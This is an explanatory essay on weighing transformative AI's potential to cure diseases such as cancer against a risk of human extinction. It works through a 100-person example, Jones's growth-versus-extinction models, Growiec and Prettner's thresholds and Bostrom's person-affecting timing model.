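# Weighing a Cure for Cancer Against a Catastrophe: Who Gains and Who Bears the Risk of a Transformative Technology

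## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change economic and social life at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Two common claims about it are that it may cure cancer, along with most other diseases that people now die of, and that it may kill everyone. Often the same person makes both claims. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. One paragraph later, he listed among its risks a loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for bioterrorism.

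If both claims are true, whether people should want the technology depends on two separate questions. The first, about distribution, is whether a higher average level of welfare can justify losses to a large number of people. This question would arise even if the technology were perfectly safe, because a new industry can enrich some people and destroy the livelihoods of others. The second, about risk, is whether benefits that will probably arrive can justify a tail risk, which is a small probability of an extreme loss. Sharing the gains equally would not settle this second question. The extreme loss here is the death of a large share of humanity (a catastrophe) or of everyone (extinction).

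A person can say yes to one question and no to the other. An economist who worries little about displaced workers may still refuse a one-in-fifty chance of extinction. Someone who would take that chance for a cure that reaches everybody may refuse it if the cure reaches a fifth of the population.

### Who makes the two claims

AI developers have made their boldest medical claims to investors. Anthropic began marketing its shares on 10 November 2026 with a video in which Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, as Constantin reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026). In their letter to investors, the company's seven co-founders wrote more cautiously of "potentially" curing such diseases. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, replied that nobody will cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within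 ten years. Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, made a similar promise in September 2025, when he linked the prospect of curing cancer to a supply of 10 gigawatts of computing power, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT boss predicts when AI could cure cancer*.

The warnings come from the same companies. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase CBS News quoted in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Wang and Soni noted in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) that few if any public companies have ever warned of possible human extinction. They also reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%. OpenAI's *AI progress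 and recommendations* (November 2025) is similar but less specific, calling the potential upsides "enormous" and the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic". A post by Altman of 24 March 2026, which TechRadar reproduced in *'AI will also present new threats to society'*, mentions cures for diseases in one sentence and new threats to society in the next.

It is hard to say how much weight these warnings deserve. Hubinger's figure is one researcher's estimate. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The length of such a list therefore proves little. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and critic of the AI companies, read the filing closely and found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it mentions existential risk only briefly and that the company downplays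 the danger "quite a lot". The pairing of promise and warning is not new. Altman told a conference in June 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that great companies would come first. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), opens with that remark.

Some critics question the promised benefit, while others focus on the danger. On a 2026 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, host Tristan Harris and his guest Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argued that executives use the promise of curing cancer to justify a dangerous race. Harris said the promise is powerful because, if AI really will cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is in effect letting people die, and the greatest risk is going too slowly. Javorsky supports AI tools for cancer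 research but doubts that superintelligence is the way to get the cures. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that Anthropic is building something that "might well kill us all" and could abandon the project altogether.

Amodei has conceded part of the critics' case. In August 2026 he wrote that the line about AI curing cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and that most people think it deceptive, as The New World reported in *Rats in a sack*. He added that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Weighing the cure against the catastrophe therefore means comparing two predictions.

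### A hundred people

A small example makes both questions precise. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 10. If the technology works, 20 of them rise to 70 and the other 80 fall to 5. There is also a 2% chance that the technology kills all 100, and death counts as a welfare of 0.

| | 20 people | 80 people | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the technology | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
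| The technology works (98%) | 70 | 5 | 18 | 5 |
| Everyone dies (2%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, so the 2% is not an estimate of the real danger and the 80 losers are not a forecast about the labour market. For illustration only, the example also assumes that everyone's welfare can be measured on a single scale and transferred between people like money. Death is set at 0 by convention. For someone who now has 10, this makes dying a loss of 10, exactly twice as bad as falling to 5, though many people would call it far worse than that. The example also leaves out later generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing.

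The mean is total welfare divided by the number of people. If the technology works, the total is 20 × 70 + 80 × 5 = 1,800, and the mean is 18, nearly double what it was before. The median is the welfare of the person in the middle when everyone is ranked from worst off to best off, and it falls from 10 to 5. Average welfare therefore rises sharply even though most people are worse off.

Calculating the mean requires adding up gains and losses across different people, which is called aggregation. Twenty people gain 60 each, for a total of 1,200, and eighty people lose 5 each, for a total of 400. The net gain is 800, or 8 per person. Weighing gains against losses is familiar within a single life. A patient puts up with a painful treatment now for the sake of health later, and the same patient gets both. It is more doubtful across lives, because some people get the gains and others bear the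 losses, so nobody in the example receives the net 800. Much also depends on whether one counts people or compares how much each has at stake, since losers outnumber winners by four to one but each winner gains twelve times what each loser loses.

Now add the danger. Expected welfare is the welfare of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. For the mean this gives

0.98 × 18 + 0.02 × 0 = 17.64.

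The chance that all 100 people die lowers the mean by only 0.36, compared with a gain of 8 when the technology works. Much of the dispute is about whether 0.36 is a sensible deduction for a one-in-fifty chance of extinction or a sign that the method is flawed.

The acceptable-risk threshold is the highest probability of catastrophe at which developing the technology is still acceptable on a given view. For someone who looks only at mean expected welfare, the threshold is the probability *p* at which (1 − *p*) × 18 equals the 10 that people already have, which is about 44%. The threshold would be the same if all 100 people shared the gains equally and had 18 each, because the mean does not depend on how welfare is distributed. Someone who goes by the median would reject the technology even at zero risk, since the median falls to 5 in the good case. This disagreement is entirely about distribution,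 so research into AI safety would not settle it.

### Prospects and outcomes

Whether the 80 losers are worse off depends on whether one judges their position before or after the outcome is known. Suppose nobody can tell in advance who the lucky 20 will be, and everyone has the same chance of being among them. Each person then has a 19.6% chance of ending at 70, a 78.4% chance of ending at 5 and a 2% chance of death. Their expected welfare is 17.64, well above the present 10. The technology therefore improves the prospects of all 100 people ex ante, meaning before anyone knows the outcome.

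Judged ex post, by how people actually end up, the technology leaves most people worse off. Eighty lose if it works, and 100 lose if it fails. Each person accepted a gamble with a good average return but a four-in-five chance of losing.

The ex ante case also requires that people not know whether they will be among the winners. Suppose they do know, because the winners own the companies or live in the countries that will get the medicines first. The expected welfare of the 20 is then 0.98 × 70 = 68.6, and that of the 80 is 0.98 × 5 = 4.9. The mean is still 17.64, but for most people the prospect is now worse than the status quo. So the more people can foresee about who will gain from AI, the less the argument from prospects applies to it. OpenAI's leaders do not assume that the benefits will be widely shared. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) recalled that many of the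 benefits of electricity reached people unevenly, and wrote that transformative technologies can make life easier for a few or expand opportunity for many.

### Is the probability fixed?

The example treats the 2% risk as fixed. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), called this "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation", because the size of the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems and on how societies govern them. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. If so, the 100 people have more than two options. They might build the same technology more slowly at a risk of, say, 0.2%, and comparing that option with the 2% one would matter more to them than comparing it with never building the technology.

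Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants much of this. He agrees that careless developers can make the danger worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he complains that Amodei asserts a good outcome without arguing for it. He thinks Amodei has to assert it, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to raise its rivals' standards. Häggström would add stopping to the list of options.

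Amodei and Mowshowitz thus agree that the probability of catastrophe depends on how people act, but they disagree about how low good conduct can bring it, which is an empirical question. Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero, so somebody still has to judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking, and for whose sake.

### Choosing for oneself and choosing for others

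People often take risks with their own lives, and others mostly let them. A climber who accepts a 2% chance of death on a mountain knows how much the summit matters to her, and she is the one who will reach it or fall. Taking a stranger up with her against his will would be a quite different act, even if the odds were the same. Extinction risk is always imposed on others in this way, because nobody can build a system that might kill everyone and limit the danger to volunteers.

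The people who choose may have unusual attitudes to risk. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who has modelled the trade-off between growth and extinction, told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person and so "may be more willing to take these gambles". He also expects attitudes to differ between countries, because an extra thousand dollars is worth more to someone poor. There may be no single attitude to risk for a developer to adopt on everyone's behalf.

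Even if the developers' tastes were perfectly average, their right to decide would still be in question. Investors who read Anthropic's prospectus can decline to buy the shares, but their neighbours have no way to opt out of the risk. The developers accept this in principle. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and Altman and Pachocki write that people, institutions and societies should shape the future, not only the companies that build the most capable systems. Neither statement specifies what would count as a say, or what should happen if the public said no.

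### The main positions

Every answer depends partly on two factual questions: whether the cure requires the dangerous system, and who would receive the cure. The positions also differ over which rule to use when weighing the cure against the risk of catastrophe.

People who go by expected welfare choose the option with the highest probability-weighted total, so they would accept the gamble in the example. A person-affecting view, as the term is used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, building the technology resembles risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. A change passes the compensation test if the 20 winners could fully compensate the 80 losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they ever do. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they give a unit of welfare more weight when it goes to one of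 the 80 than when it goes to one of the 20. Opponents of unlimited aggregation deny that small gains must outweigh one person's grave loss if enough people receive them. People who are averse to catastrophe prefer many separate deaths to a single event with the same expected number of deaths. If consent comes first, a large expected benefit does not by itself entitle anyone to expose others to a risk of death they have not accepted. Some philosophers hold that a cure for cancer and the end of humanity are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure the value of both.

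## Weighing by expected welfare: richer lives, longer lives and the chance of extinction

The example of the 100 people assumed numbers for welfare. Weighing real benefits against a chance of extinction requires first establishing how much welfare people get from a higher income or a longer life. The economist Charles Jones did this with standard economic tools. His 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, contains two models, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published a later version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024.

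### The case for a single scale

People often accept a small chance of death in return for something else, such as higher pay for a dangerous job. Economists use these choices to estimate how much people want in return for a risk. If workers each ask for an extra $10,000 to accept an additional one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, a thousand of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. Jones uses roughly this figure for the United States. Spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old might still live, it comes to $250,000 a year.

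A government that bans a technology because of a 2% risk of extinction, and so gives up a cure for cancer, has judged that the risk outweighs the cure, even if it refuses to compare them. Allowing the technology also requires a judgment about which matters more. If the government puts both on a single scale, other people can see its judgment and check it, for example by asking whether it accepts similar risks elsewhere for smaller benefits. A single scale also gives a cancer death that a faster cure would have prevented the same weight as a death that AI causes. The victim loses the same thing either way, and it is hard to say why only the death caused by AI should count.

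The value of the things people want can be measured by the risk of death they would accept to get them, instead of in money. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that calling a life twice as good arguably just means being willing to risk a 50% chance of death to have it. On this view, anyone who says that no improvement could justify any risk of death would have to say that life cannot get better at all, and few people live as if they believed that.

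### How long to run the AI

In the simpler of his two models, Jones imagines a society that can switch an advanced AI on and later off. While the AI runs, consumption per person (the goods and services each person uses) grows at a rate g, so after T years it rises from c₀ to c₀ × exp(gT). Each year of use also carries a probability δ of killing everyone, so humanity survives with probability exp(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors' consumption stays constant afterwards.

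A social planner, the economists' name for an imaginary decision-maker who wants the highest total welfare, chooses T to maximise

exp(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀ × exp(gT)).

Here u(c) is utility, the welfare a person gets each year from consuming c. N is the number of people, and ρ is the discount rate, at which the planner marks down welfare that arrives later. Both multiply the whole expression, so they have no effect on the best T. Running the AI for one more year costs each person δ × u(c) in expected utility. It also brings each person extra consumption of g × c, and every unit of that is worth u′(c), the utility of one more unit. The planner should carry on until the cost equals the gain, which happens when

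u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the left side is about 6 today. The right side is growth per unit of risk. With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the right side is 10, which is more than 6, so switching on the AI is worthwhile. As people grow richer, they have more to lose and benefit less from another dollar. The value of a year of life therefore rises, and the planner switches the AI off once that value reaches 10.

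How soon that happens depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold to raise it from 6 to 10. This takes 40 years, by which time the accumulated risk of extinction is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about 33%. When γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher, after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%.

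Jones says that he made up the 1%. If the risk is 2% a year instead, the right side falls to 5, the value of a year of life is already above that, and the planner never switches the AI on at any of these values of γ. Under log utility, doubling the annual risk therefore cuts the recommended use from 40 years to none. Nobody can currently tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

The model also overstates the benefit of AI because it assumes that the economy stops growing once the AI is turned off. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists, Houlden instead assumes 2% annual growth without AI. With utility very close to logarithmic, this shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15 and lowers the total risk of extinction from about 31% to about 14%. Houlden also models pauses for safety work and finds that they can change the results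 more than ordinary growth does.

The size of the population and the weight given to the future do not affect this decision about extinction, and Ord shows that the same is true in a much wider class of cases. Suppose a technology multiplies everyone's welfare at every future date by k. The gamble is then worth taking whenever the chance of survival is above 1/k, whatever the discount rate and however the population would have changed, because discounting shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion. A technology that made life ten times better would justify up to a 90% chance of extinction, which Ord calls "a little disconcerting". When γ is 2 in Jones's model, however, no amount of money can make life ten times better, because utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7.

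### Adding longer lives

The second model brings in the cure. Jones now lets AI reduce the death rate as well as raise growth, and he treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment when people adopt the AI. The planner should adopt it if

U(without AI) < (1 − δ) × U(with AI),

where U is total discounted welfare and δ is now the one-off probability that everyone dies. The acceptable-risk threshold is the value of δ at which both sides are equal:

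δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or, in the extreme case, becomes infinite immediately. Mortality either stays at 1% or falls to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The thresholds are as follows.

| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
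|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The middle row is easy to calculate by hand. When γ is 2, a person's utility is 7 − 1/c. The planner discounts future welfare at an effective 2% a year, made up of 1% for impatience (less the birth rate) and 1% for deaths. If everyone had the maximum utility of 7 from today, total welfare per head would be 7/0.02 = 350. People are not that rich yet, so their utility falls short by 1/c. Over the future, this shortfall adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325 without AI.

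Growth can raise welfare only by reducing the shortfall. Growth of 10% a year cuts the shortfall from 25 to 8.3, which raises total welfare to 341.7 and puts the threshold at 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%. Even infinite consumption, which removes the shortfall, raises the total only to 350 and the threshold to 7.1%. Halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate to 1.5%, which raises the maximum from 350 to 7/0.015 = 466.7. Subtracting a shortfall of 8.7 leaves a total of 458, and the threshold rises to 29%.

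Jones explains this by saying that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". A cure reduces people's chance of dying and the gamble raises it, so the planner can compare them directly. Extra consumption, however, adds less and less utility as people get richer. Someone who already lives comfortably gains little from becoming much richer, but a great deal from another hundred years at the same standard of living.

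The 29% threshold depends much more on the size of the medical gain than on economic growth. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the same formula would give a threshold of about 26%. A cure for cancer alone would not halve mortality, since most people die of other causes. If it cut the death rate by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%, and growth did not change, the threshold would be about 10%, which is still a very high risk to accept for curing one disease.

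The low thresholds for consumption depend on bounded utility, which puts a ceiling on welfare however rich people become. When γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and the planner would take any risk short of certain extinction to reach infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers γ above 1. But the ceiling may not be fixed. Houlden reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that someone with unlimited wealth today can buy medicines and devices that nobody could buy a thousand years ago. If AI invents things that make life better in new ways, the maximum may rise above 7, and growth would be worth more than the table suggests. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* doubted that wealth would lose its value for digital people who can copy and modify themselves. The same commenter also thought that the model greatly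 undervalues what extinction would destroy, which would be a reason to accept less risk.

The later version of the paper changes some of these figures, but the threshold still rises sharply in every version. Jones (2025) summarised the published results in the slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, giving a threshold of "2% or less" for growth alone when γ is 2 or 3, and about 25% when mortality halves. In his interview with SIEPR, he had said the threshold rose from 4% to "25 percent or even more".

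### Generations to come

Many philosophers think that the welfare of later generations should count as much as that of people alive today. On that view extinction would destroy far more, but in Jones's second model this makes a planner more cautious only if AI leaves mortality unchanged. In that case, as the effective discount rate falls towards zero, so does the threshold, and not even infinite consumption justifies any risk.

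The result reverses when people live longer. In one calculation, Jones lowers the discount rate until the effective rate is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. The threshold then rises to 91% when γ is 2 and consumption is infinite. Most of the increase comes from compounding population growth. The birth rate stays constant while the death rate falls, so the population grows faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future gives enormous weight to the additional people.

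Jones recognised the problem and offered a simpler case, in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles the length of their lives. The population then doubles once and stops growing, and a planner who does not discount would accept a risk of up to 50%. The later version of the paper, as Houlden describes it, separates the rate at which people discount their own future from the rate at which society discounts future generations. A person who discounts her own life at 1% a year and has a 1% annual risk of death values her future at 1/0.02, or 50 years of full welfare. If her risk of death halves, the value rises to 1/0.015, or about 67 years, and the threshold is 1 − 50/67, or about 25%. Jones reports that large risks of this order remain acceptable even if the social discount rate falls to zero. The 91% therefore comes more from compound population growth than from the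 value of a longer life.

### Rich and poor

Both models have one representative person, who has the average income and attitude to risk and receives the average gain, so the 80 losers of the earlier example do not appear in either. But Jones does use the simple model to consider differences in income, and finds that poorer people should accept more risk because a year of life is worth less to them relative to consumption.

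The difference can be large. With a 2% annual risk and γ of 2, the planner for an average American never switches the AI on. For a country whose people consume half as much, the value of a year of life is 7 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, well below the ratio of 5. Its planner would run the AI for more than five years, at a total extinction risk of about 10%. The planner accepts this risk because poorer people have more to gain from the growth, provided it reaches them, and not because their lives matter less. But the two countries cannot each choose their own level of risk, because extinction would kill the people of both.

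People also differ in their attitudes to risk. In the simple model, moving from γ = 2 to log utility (γ = 1) raised the acceptable risk from 4% to 33%. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suspect that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. The people who decide may therefore be much less averse to risk than the model's representative person.

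### Where welfare reaches zero

Jones sets the utility of death at zero, which he can do because only the difference in utility between life and death matters. He infers that difference from the estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

Growiec and Prettner also model a planner facing a very similar choice, but find far lower thresholds. In their preferred case, risk aversion is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. There, the planner would accept a one-off risk of immediate extinction of at most 0.28%. With risk aversion of 2, the limit falls to about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Like Jones's figure of 4.9%, these limits do not account for longer lives.

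Most of the gap comes from the point at which each model sets welfare to zero. Growiec and Prettner set it at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. Combined with risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Changing only that value to 6 in Growiec and Prettner's calculation raises the threshold from 0.28% to about 16%. A value of 430 would be about $17 million a year for an average American, far more than people's ordinary choices imply, so 0.28% is probably too strict as a measure of what people want. But the value of 6 comes from choices about tiny risks to one person at a time, and nobody knows whether it holds when everyone is at risk. Growiec and Prettner similarly advise caution about their own results, because the usual measure of risk aversion describes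 how people spread their consumption over time and may have little to do with how much existential risk humanity would accept.

They also calculate what the planner would give up to remove the danger. With log utility, it would sacrifice 87.5% of all consumption forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less severe than it sounds, because in an economy that grows by 30% a year, losing seven-eighths of consumption sets people back by about seven years. The same planner would run a 45% risk if the only alternative were to do without the AI. The two results are compatible, because something can be worth far more to a buyer than its price. Ord compares this to a person dying of thirst, who might rightly pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not when a shop next door sells it for a dollar. A threshold of 29% therefore doesn't justify accepting a 29% risk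 if a slower route leads to the same cure at a lower risk.

### One gamble or many

In Jones's second model, humanity takes the risk once and is then safe from AI. But further systems might follow, each with its own danger. Suppose a second AI halved mortality again, from 0.5% to 0.25%. Even if people already had all the consumption they could use, the formula would justify another risk of about 17%. If humanity took both risks at the highest justified level, its chance of survival would be only 59%. The total risk that can be justified is limited as long as utility is bounded and the effective discount rate stays above zero. With γ at 2, abolishing natural death entirely would justify a total risk of at most about 54%.

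A risk that never ends is harder to justify. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI whose danger rises as the economy grows, making extinction certain in the long run. In their preferred case, the planner never builds it. If extinction were certain to come at a known date, the planner would want that date to be at least 196 years away. These results, too, depend on the very high value of life that follows from where they set zero welfare.

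### Cures, extinction and births

The 29% threshold also depends on treating a death from disease and a death in an extinction as equally bad. They are equally bad for a person who cares only about her own survival, but Jones concedes that many people do not regard the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that having children can partly or even fully offset the risk of individual death, depending on how much people care about later generations, whereas nothing can offset extinction. If that is right, a fall in ordinary mortality should justify less extinction risk than Jones allows.

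Jones holds the birth rate constant, although an AI that doubled the human lifespan and multiplied incomes would surely affect how many children people have. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), replaces this assumption with others. The original model gave a threshold of about 30%. If AI raised population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the threshold rose to 52%. It fell to 36% when each additional person counted for less as the population grew, and to 8% when that decline was steeper. The exercise is rough, but the gap between 52% and 8% comes entirely from how much the planner values adding people to the world.

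## Weighing for people now alive: the comparison with risky surgery

Jones's results depended heavily on how much weight the planner gave to people not yet born. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, which leaves those people out. The choice is surprising because much of his earlier work stressed the vast number of people who might live in the far future.

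Bostrom starts from the fact that everyone now alive will die. About 170,000 people die every day, and without new medicine most of the others will die within a few decades. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (he avoids a precise definition), might cure all diseases and reverse ageing. It might also kill everyone. Some writers compare this gamble to Russian roulette, which a person can safely decline to play. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, she may live for several more months, but she has a small risk of dying each day, and that risk adds up. The operation could kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. She might reasonably accept a high risk, because refusing the operation would not save her.

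### Life expectancy with and without AI

Suppose people can expect to live L₀ more years on average without superintelligence, and L₁ more years if it works. If launching it has a probability p of killing everyone at once, their expected remaining life is (1 − p) × L₁. This is longer than L₀ whenever

p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

The right side is the acceptable-risk threshold for someone who cares only about living as long as possible on average. Bostrom puts L₀ at 40 years, roughly the difference between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). For L₁, he assumes new medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average, so the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

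If medicine added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, they would count as 120, and the threshold would be 67%. The threshold depends mostly on how much the new medicine could do. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. That description is fair if ageing can be abolished, which nobody has yet shown.

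A cure for cancer alone would add far less. American life tables that remove cancer as a cause of death show a gain of about three years. With L₀ at 40 and L₁ at 43, the threshold is 1 − 40/43, or about 7%. *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projects 30.7 million cancer deaths in the United States between 2030 and 2064, with 380 million years of life lost, or about 12 years per victim. If between a fifth and a quarter of people die of cancer, the average loss across the whole population is two and a half to three years, which is similar to the life-table estimate.

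The gain is only three years, even though cancer kills so many people, because most victims are old. Someone who survives cancer at 75 will soon be at risk from heart disease or dementia. A model with the same death rate at every age leaves this out. In such a model, if removing cancer cut the death rate by a fifth, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 50 and the threshold would be 20%. The 10% that Jones's formula gave for a similar cure is too high for the same reason.

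### The price of a year's delay

Cancer killed 9.96 million people worldwide in 2020, according to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist. Ten million deaths a year is 0.12% of a world population of about 8.2 billion, so delaying a cure by one year would cause as many expected deaths as a 0.12% chance of extinction. Deaths from all causes, at 170,000 a day, come to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population.

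Suppose a developer could cure cancer today with a system that had a 2% chance of killing everyone, and could lower that chance to 1% by working on safety for another year. Waiting would save 82 million lives in expectation, but 10 million people would die of cancer during the year. Even if the system could prevent every death from any cause, waiting would save more lives than the 62 million lost that year. If a year's work lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, waiting would save 8 million lives in expectation, fewer than the 10 million lost to cancer.

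This arithmetic assumes that the cure is available immediately and works for every patient. If only half of patients ever received it, a year's delay would cause half as many deaths. The arithmetic also counts deaths rather than years of life lost. An American who dies of cancer loses about 12 years, while the average victim of an extinction would lose about 40. If the 12-year figure holds worldwide, a year's delay in curing cancer loses as many years of life as a 0.04% chance of extinction. This correction does not apply to a technology that abolishes ageing, because then anyone who died too early to benefit would lose centuries, whatever killed them.

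### When to launch

The 97% threshold compares launching now with never launching. In practice developers could also launch later, after more work on safety. In Bostrom's basic timing model, this work reduces the risk of extinction by a fixed percentage every year, while 2.5% of people (one in 40) die each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work adds more to people's expected remaining life than the deaths in that year take away. If p₀ is the risk today, r the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

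t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay at all if this comes out negative. The formula gives the following results.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
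| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| *Launch once the risk is down to* | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

At a given starting risk, the wait is usually longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate. A short wait is enough if the risk falls by 90% a year, while at 1% a year waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. The last row shows how much risk remains at the best moment to launch. When the risk falls by 10% a year, someone who wants the longest average life should launch at a 19% chance of killing everyone, because waiting another year would lower that chance by only about two percentage points, and 2.5% of people would die during that year.

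But 2.5% is far more than the share of people who actually die each year. Bostrom gets this figure by assuming that everyone has the same annual risk of death at every age. The true share is about 0.76%, because most people are young or middle-aged and will not die for decades. If we put 0.76% into the formula and the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year, the risk at which it is best to launch drops from 19% to about 6%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best delay is then about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, Bostrom's assumption makes waiting look much worse than it is.

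Discounting future years of life also favours waiting. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33, and 40 years are worth 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. In the example where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, again with 2.5% of people dying each year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years.

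If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the threshold goes back up to 72%, and launching at once is again best in that example. When the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life sooner. But with the same discount rate and rate of progress, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at a risk above 34%, because waiting would improve the chance of reaching it.

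People may also value each additional year less, the more years they already have. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He uses an estimate from health economics which implies that a life twice as long is about 1.7 times as valuable. Someone with that preference would accept at most a 40% risk of death to double her remaining years. With discounting and a doubled quality of life, this preference lowers the threshold from 72% to 61%. Without the better quality of life, the threshold falls from 44% to 35%, which is not far from the 29% that Jones found for halving mortality. Health economics estimates of this kind come from studies of how people value ordinary lengths of life, so it's unclear whether we can learn much from them about lives of many centuries.

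The short delays therefore depend on several debatable assumptions, including that only existing people count. An earlier timing model, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), suggested that humanity as a whole could rationally accept risks of a few percent. Binder found even that surprising, and worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept higher risks.

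### Why pause just before deployment

Safety work may not progress at a steady rate. Until developers have built a superintelligent system, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for failures, and use its abilities to help make it safer. Bostrom expects very fast progress for the first weeks or months then, and fast progress for about another year. He expects progress to slow after that because researchers will have solved the easier problems.

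The table shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the system is ready and has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a year of intensive work can halve that. While the risk is falling by 50% a year, the developers should wait until it is down to 3.4%. After a year it is 10%. If it then starts falling by only 10% a year, launching is worthwhile at any risk below 19%. The developers should then launch at once, because further work has become too slow to justify waiting, even though a 10% chance of extinction remains.

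It can even make sense to hurry through the earlier stage to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, superintelligence would by default become possible in five years, but for some starting risks the best plan is to speed up and launch after 1.3 years. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy depends on his guess about when safety work is most productive. If researchers learned as much from weaker systems, there would be less reason to hurry.

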